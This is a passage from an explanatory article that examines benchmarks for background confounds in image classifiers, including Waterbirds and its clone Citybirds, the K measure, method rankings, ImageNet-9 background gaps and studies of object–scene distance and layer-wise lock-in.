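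When the researchers knew the signal and examined images that contained it, heat maps could pick out the tag and the stripes but did not reliably show the blur. The maps also falsely highlighted the tag in normal networks that ignored it. On images without the signal, none of the methods conclusively distinguished a faulty network from a normal one. In a second user study with 200 participants, those who received no warning did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method. Among those who were warned, only the users of one method, which tests a concept the user names in advance, conclusively rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations differently and argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all.

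The spurious score shows whether a single trained network uses the signal. Like a paired variant, it relies on edited inputs to that network. K instead compares two networks to describe the dataset they learned from, given a particular architecture and starting point. Both measures can detect a confound only after someone has named it.

### What the equal values show

K is 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, which suggests that town and country backgrounds are not a much weaker or stronger confound than land and water, at least for the network Bell and colleagues used. If a method did well on Waterbirds and badly on Citybirds, a difference in confound strength would therefore be a less likely explanation.

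The matching K values don't show that the two datasets are equally hard, or hard for the same reasons. Suppose the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, while the ERM model gives it 0.20 and 0.16. Both ratios are 3.75, so K is 1.32 each time, but the second dataset is harder for both models. Reporting the two losses separately would show this. The agreement to two decimal places is also partly due to chance, since the scripts choose the 56 waterbirds on land at random.

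The match is also weaker evidence for K than it might seem. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), the psychology paper that introduced convergent validity, distinguishes it from reliability. Agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait shows reliability, while agreement between very different ways is evidence of validity. In one of the paper's examples, a shared method produced far more agreement than a shared trait. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

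Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in AI benchmarks when they ran 53 language models on 56 of them for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. In some cases, benchmarks with a common format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. One test of social bias ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Waterbirds and Citybirds have nearly everything in common except the scenery, so by Campbell and Fiske's distinction their equal K is mostly a sign of reliability. Campbell and Fiske also require a measure to give different results where the thing measured differs, and the low K of Animals vs. Plants is some evidence that K does this.

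The result also comes from only one kind of network, since every K for images was calculated with the same pretrained ResNet-50. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing these values with those from BERT, a language model. A network with different pretraining might recognise streets much more easily than lakes, and the two K values could then diverge. Repeating the calculation with several kinds of network would test this with little computation, since each K needs only two trained models.

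Finally, K requires group labels, which researchers may have to estimate for ordinary photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared correction methods using true group labels and labels estimated by a program called SpRAy. In some cases, one method's results differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two. Some of the study's validation sets had only two images in each minority group, too few for choosing settings reliably. If K is computed from labels and groups like these, a low value could be due to a weak confound or to poor labels.

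## Do methods rank the same on the original and the clone?

The equal K values for Waterbirds and Citybirds involve only ERM and reweighting, but Bell and colleagues ran 22 methods on both datasets. They used SubpopBench, the software library that Yang and colleagues used for their comparison. For each method, they tried 16 random settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and reported worst-group accuracy on the test set over three random seeds. Group labels were available throughout.

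Every method's settings were therefore tuned again on Citybirds. The results show whether a method can do well on both datasets after tuning, but not whether settings that work for water and land backgrounds also work for town and country.

### Scores are more spread out on Citybirds

| | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ERM's accuracy over the groups | 12.65 | 15.57 |
| Spread of worst-group accuracy over the methods | 5.31 | 11.01 |
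| Convergent validity | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Best method | LISA, 86.98% | Reweighting, 90.50% |

Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. The first shows that accuracy under ordinary training (ERM) varies across the four groups on both datasets, somewhat more on Citybirds. The difference of about three points is not large for ERM. In Yang and colleagues' run, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points between seeds. A shift of that size in one group would change the spread over four groups by about two points.

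The spread over methods is twice as large on Citybirds. This may mean that Citybirds is better at separating good methods from bad ones, but it could also come from one very bad result. If 21 methods were spread out as they are on Waterbirds, a single method scoring about 46 points below their average would raise the standard deviation to 11. A collapse like this happened in Yang and colleagues' run on the CelebA portraits, where MMD, a method meant to make a network's features similar across groups, scored 24.4% and ERM scored 62.6%.

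Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K, so the difference in K between either one and any third benchmark is the same. Both have a convergent validity of 0.41, which means that as this difference grows, their agreement with other benchmarks falls at the same overall rate. The methods could still rank differently on the two datasets.

### Four methods with scores on both datasets

Bell and colleagues print scores on both datasets for only four methods:

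| Method | Waterbirds | Rank | Citybirds | Rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 86.98 | 1 | 88.52 | 3 | +1.54 |
| Reweighting | 86.68 | 2 | 90.50 | 1 | +3.82 |
| Resampling | 85.57 | 3 | 88.16 | 4 | +2.59 |
| GroupDRO | 84.79 | 4 | 89.46 | 2 | +4.67 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, it is

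ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. Counting pairs also gives a correlation of 0, because three of the six pairs of methods are in the same order on both datasets and three are in the opposite order.

The correlation of zero is only weak evidence that the two datasets measure different things, because small changes in the scores could change it a lot. The four methods span only 2.19 points on Waterbirds and 2.34 on Citybirds. If the worst group is the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, an accuracy of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/642), which is 1.3 points at 87% and 1.2 points at 90%. If it is the 2,255 images of landbirds on water, the standard error is about 0.7 points.

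All the methods are tested on the same birds, so part of this error cancels when comparing them. If two methods differ on 10% of the 642 birds, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the gap between them is about √64/642, or 1.2 points. At that rate, the gap between the best and worst of the four methods is less than two standard errors on either dataset. Averaging over three seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every seed is tested on the same birds.

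LISA leads reweighting by 0.30 points on Waterbirds, or about two birds in 642. If the two methods' results on those birds were swapped, ρ would be 0.4. On Citybirds, LISA leads resampling by 0.36 points, and different results on three birds would change ρ to −0.4.

The choice of methods also affects ρ. These four have published scores because each came first in something. LISA was best on Waterbirds, reweighting was best on Citybirds, and GroupDRO and resampling had the highest averages over two sets of benchmarks. A single method that won on both datasets would have appeared once and counted as agreement. With two different winners, ρ can't be higher than 0.8, and it would average −0.2 if the remaining positions were random. Each winner's score on the dataset it won probably also includes some luck.

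*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) interprets low rank correlations in a similar way. It examines 34 metrics for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler features. It ranks variants of these tools after training them with different random seeds, then compares the rankings. It interprets a correlation near zero as the absence of a detectable ranking rather than active disagreement, which is also the better interpretation for the four methods here.

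### The same dataset, run twice

Agreement between two separate runs on Waterbirds provides a baseline. Yang and colleagues had already run the same four methods on it with the same library. They ranked LISA first, followed by reweighting, GroupDRO and resampling. Bell and colleagues' order differs only in the last two places, so ρ between the two runs is 0.8. The correlation with the Citybirds order is 0.4 using Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds order and zero using Bell and colleagues', so the apparent agreement between original and clone depends on which run of the original is used.

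The scores changed much more than the order. Resampling rose from 77.7% in the earlier run to 85.57% in the later one, and GroupDRO rose from 78.6% to 84.79%. These increases of about eight and six points are larger than any of the four methods' changes between Waterbirds and Citybirds. The runs differed in that Yang and colleagues chose settings for the earlier one using the test set. That should have raised their scores, but these two were lower. Perhaps the random search happened to draw better settings the second time.

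DFR's Waterbirds score, by contrast, fell from 91.0% in the earlier run to at most 86.98%, LISA's winning score, in the later one. A controlled comparison was attractive because DFR dropped from first on Waterbirds to second worst on NICO++. But Bell and colleagues report no Citybirds score for DFR, so it is unclear whether its success on Waterbirds depends on the original scenes.

Rankings of language models can also change when researchers repeat a test. When Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an existing collection of results, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks. On four others it was only 0.25, probably because the two projects prompted the models differently, which affected the format of the answers. Researchers who compare a benchmark with its clone therefore need to rerun the original as well, or they may attribute differences to the new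 backgrounds that actually come from the procedure.

*BenchBrowser* (2026), a method for finding test questions that measure a particular skill, checks how much small samples alone can change model rankings. It ranks the models on random subsets of a full set of questions and measures how well these rankings match the full one. Disagreement between two sets of questions counts as evidence that they measure different things only if it exceeds the disagreement due to sampling. Researchers could run a similar check on Waterbirds by ranking the methods on random halves of the birds in its worst group, then comparing the agreement between halves with the agreement between Waterbirds and Citybirds.

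### Agreement over all 22 methods

The correlation over all 22 methods would be more informative than the order of four leading methods. Bell and colleagues plot it as a point in a figure showing how agreement between benchmarks changes with the difference in K, but don't give its value in the text.

It could be high even though the correlation among the four leaders is zero. When two sets of scores have a correlation of r, picking out methods from a narrow range usually lowers it. If u is the spread within the narrow range divided by the full spread, the expected correlation is

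r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter. On Waterbirds, the top four methods have a standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with 5.31 for all methods, so u is 0.19. A correlation of 0.9 across all methods would fall to about 0.37 among the top four, without accounting for how they were chosen. With only four methods, an observed correlation of zero would be unsurprising.

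In the published scores, the leading methods on one dataset are close to the top on the other, although their exact order changes. LISA is two points behind the best method on Citybirds, which is less than a fifth of the standard deviation across methods. Reweighting is 0.3 points behind the best on Waterbirds.

A high correlation over all the methods would also need careful interpretation. In Yang and colleagues' Waterbirds run, ERM, focal loss and several others scored around 70%, while LISA, DFR and reweighting scored close to 90%. If the weak methods stay weak on Citybirds and the strong ones stay strong, the correlation will be high even if the rankings within each group change. That correlation would help someone decide whether to use a mitigation method at all, but not whether to choose LISA or reweighting.

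### Choosing a method from the nearest benchmark

Bell and colleagues also advised anyone with a new dataset to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with always using GroupDRO, which had the highest average over all benchmarks, and with always using resampling, which had the highest average over those they judged valid.

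| Test dataset | Nearest benchmark | Its best method | Score | GroupDRO | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | CBLoss | 87.41 | 87.22 | 85.37 |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | Reweighting | 73.95 | 71.82 | 74.21 |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | LISA | 88.52 | 89.46 | 88.16 |
| CMNIST | Waterbirds | LISA | 71.09 | 70.83 | 70.99 |
| MetaShift | CMNIST | LISA | 72.31 | 75.90 | 80.00 |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | Resampling | 35.56 | 33.33 | 35.56 |
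| Waterbirds | Citybirds | Reweighting | 86.68 | 84.79 | 85.57 |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | Focal loss | 59.25 | 58.65 | 58.81 |

CheXpert contains chest X-rays, CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, and MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. CBLoss is a variant of reweighting.

Bell and colleagues report that choosing a method by the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. On one of the five, NICO++, this rule selected resampling and so tied with it. The other four wins are by 0.10, 0.19, 0.44 and 1.11 points. The largest difference in the table is a loss of 7.69 points on MetaShift. Averaged over the eight datasets, the rule does about 0.3 points better than always using GroupDRO and 0.5 points worse than always using resampling. This is weak support for choosing methods by K.

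Waterbirds and Citybirds are each other's nearest benchmark. They have the same K and the same birds, so they are as well suited to the rule as any pair could be, yet the rule wins in only one direction. Reweighting, the best method on Citybirds, beats both fixed choices on Waterbirds, but LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, loses to GroupDRO on Citybirds. Each of the rule's choices is within two points of the best available score.

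The pair also shows a limit of K. When K is rounded to two decimals, CheXpert is as close to Waterbirds as to Citybirds, and so is CMNIST. But the two bird datasets have different best methods, and the rule used Citybirds for CheXpert and Waterbirds for CMNIST. Differences in K too small to mean anything therefore decided which method to recommend.

Including the clone doesn't appear to inflate the rule's success, even though it gives Waterbirds an unusually close neighbour. Leaving Citybirds out removes one of the rule's losses and changes two other rows. The nearest benchmark for Waterbirds becomes CheXpert, whose best method is CBLoss, and the nearest for CheXpert becomes Waterbirds, whose best method is LISA. Bell and colleagues don't report CBLoss's score on Waterbirds or LISA's on CheXpert, but Yang and colleagues' earlier run provides a rough guide. CBLoss scored 86.2% on Waterbirds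 in that run, well ahead of GroupDRO and resampling. LISA scored 75.6% on CheXpert, against 74.5% for GroupDRO and 75.3% for resampling.

If both results held, the rule would have five wins, one tie and one loss on seven datasets. If we don't borrow scores from the earlier run, it has three wins, one tie, one loss and two unknown results. So the rule's modest success doesn't seem to depend on the clone, though removing the clone could change which method has the best average over the valid benchmarks. The small margins and the large loss on MetaShift remain whether or not Citybirds is included.

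### What success and failure on a clone can show

Suppose a method does well on Waterbirds for one of three reasons. It may reduce reliance on backgrounds in general, it may happen to suit the forests and lakes in Waterbirds, or it may depend on something Waterbirds and Citybirds share, such as a shortage of waterbirds that the method corrects. The chances of success below are made up, but they show how differently a clone and an entirely new dataset test these explanations.

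| Explanation for success on Waterbirds | Chance of success on a clone | Chance of success on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| General robustness to backgrounds | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Suits the original scenes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Depends on the shared design | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A robust method is less likely to succeed on a new dataset than on the clone because it could fail there for unrelated reasons, such as a large number of classes. If the three explanations start out equally likely, success on the clone raises the probability of general robustness from 33% to 43%, and success on the new dataset raises it to 54%. Failure on the clone cuts it to 11%, but failure on the new dataset cuts it only to 18%. Under these assumptions, the clone is better for exposing a false claim of robustness, while success on a new dataset gives stronger support to a true one.

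If a method also succeeds on the clone, it is much less likely that it merely suits the original scenes. However, this success doesn't show whether the method is robust in general or depends on the design the two benchmarks share. In the example, those two explanations remain equally likely. The design shared by Waterbirds and Citybirds includes the pasted cut-outs, the pretrained network, the group labels and a few landbirds wrongly labelled as waterbirds.

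All four methods with published scores did better on Citybirds than on Waterbirds, so their success probably doesn't depend on forests and lakes. ERM's accuracy varies widely between groups on Citybirds, and K is as high as on Waterbirds, so the urban and rural backgrounds do mislead models. If they didn't, the methods' scores would mean little, a problem that *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* describes in other robustness tests.

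None of the four methods comes close to failing. A drop of two points, or a fall from first place to third, is within the noise. A method would clearly fail if it dropped to around ERM's level on the clone and stayed there with new seeds and a new hyperparameter search. Even then, it might reduce reliance on some kinds of background, but we could no longer claim that it works on backgrounds in general.

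A clone is useful as a control because it overlaps so much with the original, though one objection is that this overlap makes the second test nearly redundant. If a method does well on Waterbirds and badly on Citybirds, the likely causes are the scenery and chance differences in how the scripts assign birds to backgrounds. A failure on NICO++ has many more possible causes. Changing more of the dataset would make failure harder to explain, although it would also make success more impressive.

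A clone of Waterbirds always has two classes and four groups, so new datasets can reveal weaknesses that it cannot. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) introduces datasets that vary these numbers and compares eight methods on them, training more than 5,000 models. With more groups, the methods had difficulty closing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The study also varied whether networks learn the confound early or late in training. When they learned it late, methods that have to guess the groups did so less accurately. Citybirds could show a similar effect only if networks learned town and country at a different stage from water and land.

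### Later use of Citybirds

Other researchers appear not to have adopted Citybirds since Bell and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Waterbirds is still common. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering a network's internal representation of an image, uses it, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* combines it with Spawrious, a set of dog-breed images. Alavi uses both datasets and adds UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with urban and country backgrounds. UrbanCars has similar scenery to Citybirds, but it is a new dataset rather than a clone of Waterbirds because it replaces the birds with cars and adds a second confound.

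The published Citybirds scores therefore all come from one group's experiments, and probably no one has tested newer methods with this control. Adding one method to Bell and colleagues' comparison would take only 19 training runs.

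## Same object, different background at test time

Paired variants show the same object in front of different backgrounds. They test a single trained classifier, whose predictions would ideally be the same for every background, whereas a clone tests a training method.

If F is the classifier and "x with b" is the picture of object x in front of background b, then F is invariant to the background when

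F(x with b) = F(x with b′)

for every object x and every pair of backgrounds b and b′. In the strict version, F gives the scores for all classes, and none of them may change. In a looser version, only the top label has to stay the same. A gull whose "waterbird" score drops from 4 over the ocean to 1 in a forest violates the strict version even if the label is still "waterbird".

A classifier can be perfectly invariant and still be bad, for example if it always answers "landbird". A single pair of backgrounds can disprove invariance, but no finite test can prove it, because the definition covers every pair. Comparing accuracies can also hide changes that cancel out. If new backgrounds turn 8 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 3 points, but at least 13 answers have changed.

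### ImageNet-9 and its background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9 for tests of this kind. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images, and then made seven edited versions of the dataset.

| Version | Object | Background |
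|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Rectangle filled with strips of the background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in the list |

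ImageNet provides rectangles around many objects but no outlines. Xiao and colleagues estimated the outlines with a program called GrabCut and removed very bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The Mixed versions take their backgrounds from Only-BG-T, where repeated strips of the surrounding scene cover the original object. They chose not to fill the hole with a neural network because it might have learned, for example, to put an insect on a flower.

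Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would combine the effect of changing the background's class with the effects of editing the image. The pasted objects have rough edges, some carry traces of their old background, and the new scenes contain repeated strips. Mixed-Same has all these flaws too, but its backgrounds come from the same class as the object. It therefore serves as a placebo edit, an edit of the same kind that leaves the confound (here, the background's class) unchanged. Xiao and colleagues define the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

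The table shows results, in per cent, for two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other was trained on only the nine broad classes, using IN-9L, which has about four times as many training images as ImageNet-9.

| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| IN-9L | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

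The ImageNet-trained network loses 19.9 points between the original images and Mixed-Rand. It loses 13.9 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class, so only the other 6.0 can be attributed to the background's class. Without Mixed-Same as a control, someone might have attributed all 19.9 points to backgrounds of the wrong class.

The control also changes the comparison between the networks. Their accuracy drops by nearly the same amount from the original images, 19.9 and 20.7 points, but the gap is more than twice as large for the network trained on IN-9L. That network also does much better on backgrounds alone (43.6% on Only-BG-T, against 17.8%). Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

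The 6.0 points understate the effect of backgrounds. Mixed-Rand must sometimes draw a scene from the object's own class, because otherwise a network could rule out the scene's class. If this happens for one image in nine, the average loss from a scene of another class is 6.0 × 9/8, or about 6.8 points. The nine classes are also very broad. A husky photographed in snow may be moved to a living room from another dog picture, so a network that associates huskies with snow loses a clue even though the class still matches. Some of the 13.9 points may therefore reflect reliance on backgrounds as well as damage from the editing.

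A classifier with a moderate background gap can still be far from invariant, because the gap is an average and doesn't show the effect of the worst backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that caused the classifier to predict the background's class. One background from an insect photograph led the IN-9L network to classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

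### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks on the edited versions themselves. The accuracies, in per cent, show what a network gains and loses when the backgrounds in its training images carry no information about the label:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95 | 73.80 | 53.58 | 48.77 | 40.54 |
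| Mixed-Same | 75.01 | 74.40 | 51.36 | 45.41 | 41.58 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.23 | 71.33 | 71.53 | 71.09 | 14.62 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.32 | 48.49 | 53.28 | 78.07 | 8.22 |

Training on Mixed-Rand instead of the original images raised accuracy by about 18 points on Mixed-Rand and 22 on Mixed-Next. The background gap fell from 20.2 points to roughly zero. When shown backgrounds alone, the network was right 14.62% of the time, not far above the 11% expected from guessing.

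Accuracy on the original photographs, however, fell by 12.7 points. Most of that drop probably comes from training on composites rather than from losing the background as a useful clue, because the network trained on Mixed-Same could still use the background and lost 10.9 points on the originals. Some of the remaining 1.8-point difference may be chance variation between training runs.

The last row shows why randomising the background is safer than swapping it by a fixed rule. In Mixed-Next, a bird always has a background from the next class in the list, so the background still predicts the class perfectly. The network trained on these images did best on Mixed-Next but fell to 52.32% on original photographs. On backgrounds alone it scored below chance, as expected if it had learned to associate each background with the wrong class.

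Xiao and colleagues also estimated that the network trained on the originals needed the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted images that it classified correctly in the original version but not on Mixed-Rand. The 35% is probably an overestimate because, like the gap measured from the original images, it can include errors caused by an object's rough edges or unfamiliar setting. The network's accuracy fell by 32.4 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand, and 12.2 of those points had already been lost on Mixed-Same.

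### Why ImageNetBG failed as a benchmark

Yang and colleagues' benchmark library includes ImageNetBG, a dataset derived from ImageNet-9. Bell and colleagues found that it failed all three of their tests of a benchmark: ERM failure, discriminative power and convergent validity. With ordinary training (ERM), the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. The standard deviation across methods was 2.16 points, compared with 5.31 on Waterbirds, and convergent validity was 0.03, compared with 0.41.

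These results are more informative about how the library uses the data than about the paired images. Bell and colleagues describe ImageNetBG as the original images of IN-9L. It has no background labels, so mitigation methods use the class labels as groups. A fish in the sea and a fish on a kitchen table then belong to the same group, and worst-group accuracy can't separate the harm done by a misleading background from the difficulty of recognising fish.

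The missing labels also make K uninformative. IN-9L has equal numbers of images in each class, so when the classes are the groups, reweighting gives every image the same weight and is no different from ordinary training. K should then be close to zero however much the network relies on backgrounds, and Bell and colleagues' value was −0.01.

It is less clear which images the methods were tested on. The best worst-group accuracy on ImageNetBG was 78.22%. That would be low for the original photographs, on which Xiao and colleagues' IN-9L network averaged 96.3%, but it is close to that network's 75.6% on Mixed-Rand. The test set may therefore have contained composites with random backgrounds. Even if it did, calculating the background gap would also require a score on Mixed-Same.

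Bell and colleagues' verdict is sound for ImageNetBG as a test of group robustness, but it does not extend to the comparison of Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand. A network trained on IN-9L showed a gap of 14.3 points between those two sets, although judging by K the backgrounds should hardly matter. Researchers still use the version without background labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) includes ImageNetBG among its benchmarks and lists its attributes as not available.

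### Backgrounds at increasing distance

ImageNet-9 offers only a few kinds of mismatch. A dog counts as mismatched whether its background comes from a carnivore photograph or a fish photograph, though the fish background is much stranger. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k in *How Far Is Too Far?* to study how recognition changes as object and background become less related.

They started with ImageNet photographs that already had outlines of the objects. They removed the objects, filled the holes with an image-editing network, and checked each result by eye, which left them with 1,137 empty scenes. A separate library holds 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects onto 260 of the scenes to make 953,862 composites, then tested 35 pretrained models without further training.

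The distance between an object and a scene depends on the class of the object that the scene originally contained. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists for classes i and j, the distance between the classes is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The distance between two classes is small when the classifier relies on similar features for both. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked the classes from nearest to farthest. In a scene that used to contain a hen, other birds rank near the top.

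Accuracy fell with distance for all 35 models. The drop from the nearest 25 ranks to the farthest 25 ranged from about 9 to 19 points and averaged 14.5. Both groups consist of composites, so, as with Mixed-Same, the drop excludes any general loss of accuracy from cutting and pasting.

#### Placement, size and edges

The decline could have other causes if, for example, distant objects were smaller or closer to the edge of the picture. Bersch and colleagues chose each object's position and initial size at random, without regard to distance. They then checked 18 properties of the composites, including position, size and shape. None had an absolute correlation with distance above 0.027. The area of the object's bounding box made the largest estimated contribution to the decline, 0.38 of the 14.5 points.

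They also fitted regressions that use the distance rank to predict whether a model is right, adding controls step by step. The slopes are medians over the 35 models, in percentage points per 100 ranks.

| Controls | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | −0.929 |
| Placement and size | −0.979 |
| Also the average difficulty of each background | −0.977 |
| Also the average difficulty of each cut-out object | −0.608 |

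The slope stayed clearly negative for every model at every step. To control for edges, the researchers measured differences in brightness and colour across the object's outline in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. Adding these measurements to the full set of controls changed the median slope in that sample only from −0.585 to −0.583.

Controlling for the cut-outs made the largest difference, and this control comes closest to a paired test. The nearest and farthest groups contain different mixtures of objects, so the raw decline of 14.5 points reflects differences in objects as well as backgrounds. Giving each cut-out its own baseline compares an object with itself in other scenes. This reduces the decline to 9.9 points, which is the better estimate of the background's effect on a fixed object. None of these controls can rule out visual clashes between a particular object and background,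 such as lighting on the object that doesn't suit the scene.

#### What the distance measures

The steady decline is an average over scenes. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. This happened more often in scenes shaped by people, such as roads and rooms, than in natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about which objects belong in them, but they did not test this.

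The result also depends on how the distance is defined. Eight of the ten classifiers used to compute the distance were among the 35 tested models, which could make the result circular. But models from unrelated families also declined, by 13.3 points on average. The decline was 12.0 points when the distance came from the weights of new final layers trained on three networks that had learned their features without labels. When the distance was instead based on how similar the pictures of two classes are in the features of one of those networks, DINOv2, accuracy fell and then rose to about 2 points above its starting level. Distances based on a database of word meanings also gave a U-shaped curve.

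This pattern probably arises from how classifiers score classes. The score for class i is roughly wᵢ · h, where h is the list of features the network finds in the picture. If the object and the background contribute separate parts to h, a background that raises the score of its usual class will also raise the scores of classes with similar weights. This assumption would fit Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that object and background scores nearly add up on Waterbirds. The background would then raise the correct class's score somewhat when that class is similar to the background's usual class, and little or not at all when it is distant. Any model that uses backgrounds should therefore tend to decline along this scale, while a perfectly invariant one should not once the cut-outs are controlled for. The decline is good evidence against invariance, but it does not show that models respond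 to how odd a scene would look to a person.

Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them to classify it. In one type of error, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes switched to the runner-up, based partly on how tightly the runner-up's patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same images they used to measure this gain, so it could be smaller on new ones.

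### Tracing a background through the layers

*Inference Dynamics* uses paired images to study where in a network the background affects the answer. Its main tests use UrbanCars and the Waterbirds pairs described earlier, in which the second image has the opposite type of background.

The researchers run both pictures through the same trained network and save the internal values at each layer. They then repeat the run on the original picture but, at one chosen layer, replace the values at the background's positions with those from the second picture. The rest of the network continues as usual. If z is the original score for the predicted class, z′ the score for the second picture and z_l the score after a replacement at layer l, the share of the background's effect that the replacement removes is

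W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z′)

Suppose the "landbird" score is 6 with a forest background and 2 with a lake background. If replacing the background values at some layer lowers the forest score to 3, then W_l is (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, meaning the replacement removed three-quarters of the background's effect on the score.

The replacement removes most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones, because by then information about the background has spread to other positions, including those of the bird. The study calls this "lock-in" and considers it to have begun when W_l is at most 0.2 for three layers in a row. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and network, and typically began about 60% of the way through the layers. Covering up the background's positions in a late layer would therefore leave much of its influence in place.

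Part of this pattern follows from how the networks work. One of the two networks tested is a vision transformer, which collects information for its final answer in a separate unit called the class token, and the experiment never replaces this token. In the standard design, the answer depends only on the class token after the last layer, so replacing anything else there can't change the answer. The depth at which lock-in begins is therefore more informative than the fact that it happens.

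The study also tested a correction that tries to reconstruct what the internal values would be without the background's influence. Applying it before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than applying it afterwards. But for this comparison, the researchers picked the best layer on each side of lock-in using the correct label and the second picture, neither of which would be available in practice.

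#### How screening limits the results

Before measuring anything, the researchers screen the image pairs in two stages. The first checks the quality of the edit. The bird's pixels must be almost unchanged, and a separate network must rate the bird as highly similar in both pictures. The researchers also inspect 100 random pairs for each dataset and type of edit, and revise the procedure if more than 5% have visible faults. These checks don't depend on the tested classifier's responses, so they should not favour a particular result.

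The second stage keeps only the pairs in which the new background lowers the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. This threshold is reasonable because W_l divides by the size of that change and becomes meaningless when the change is close to zero. But it also means the researchers select pairs by the effect they are studying, so the lock-in rates describe only cases in which the background mattered and don't measure how often it matters. A nearly invariant classifier could have a lock-in rate of 90% among the few pairs that passed.

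Selection can even make a consistent effect appear where there is none. If new backgrounds changed a classifier's score at random, with normally distributed changes that had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of the pairs would pass the screening. The average drop among them would be about 0.76. Each drop would be real, but it would depend on the particular scenes and not on whether they showed land or water.

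The screening also makes networks harder to compare, because each network is tested on the pairs that affected it. A drop of 0.5 may be large for one network and small for another if their scores have different ranges. To estimate how much a classifier relies on backgrounds, researchers would need the change in score for every pair that passed the quality checks, including pairs where the score stayed the same or rose.

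## Removing the minority groups or adding a second confound

Paired images don't change how a classifier is trained. Researchers can find out what a mitigation method needs from the training set by changing that set. Citybirds isn't suited to this because it keeps the group sizes of Waterbirds and has only one planted confound. Other experiments remove the minority groups from training or plant a second confound.

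### Waterbirds without the exceptions

In June 2026, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* compared eight ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Each method ran once on the full training set and once on only the 4,555 images whose background matches the bird. Both tests covered all four groups. Two of the methods use masks to separate the object from the background: the paper's own AutoBackSwap and a method that Chang, Adam and Goldenberg introduced in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021).

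The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | With minority groups | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| GroupDRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
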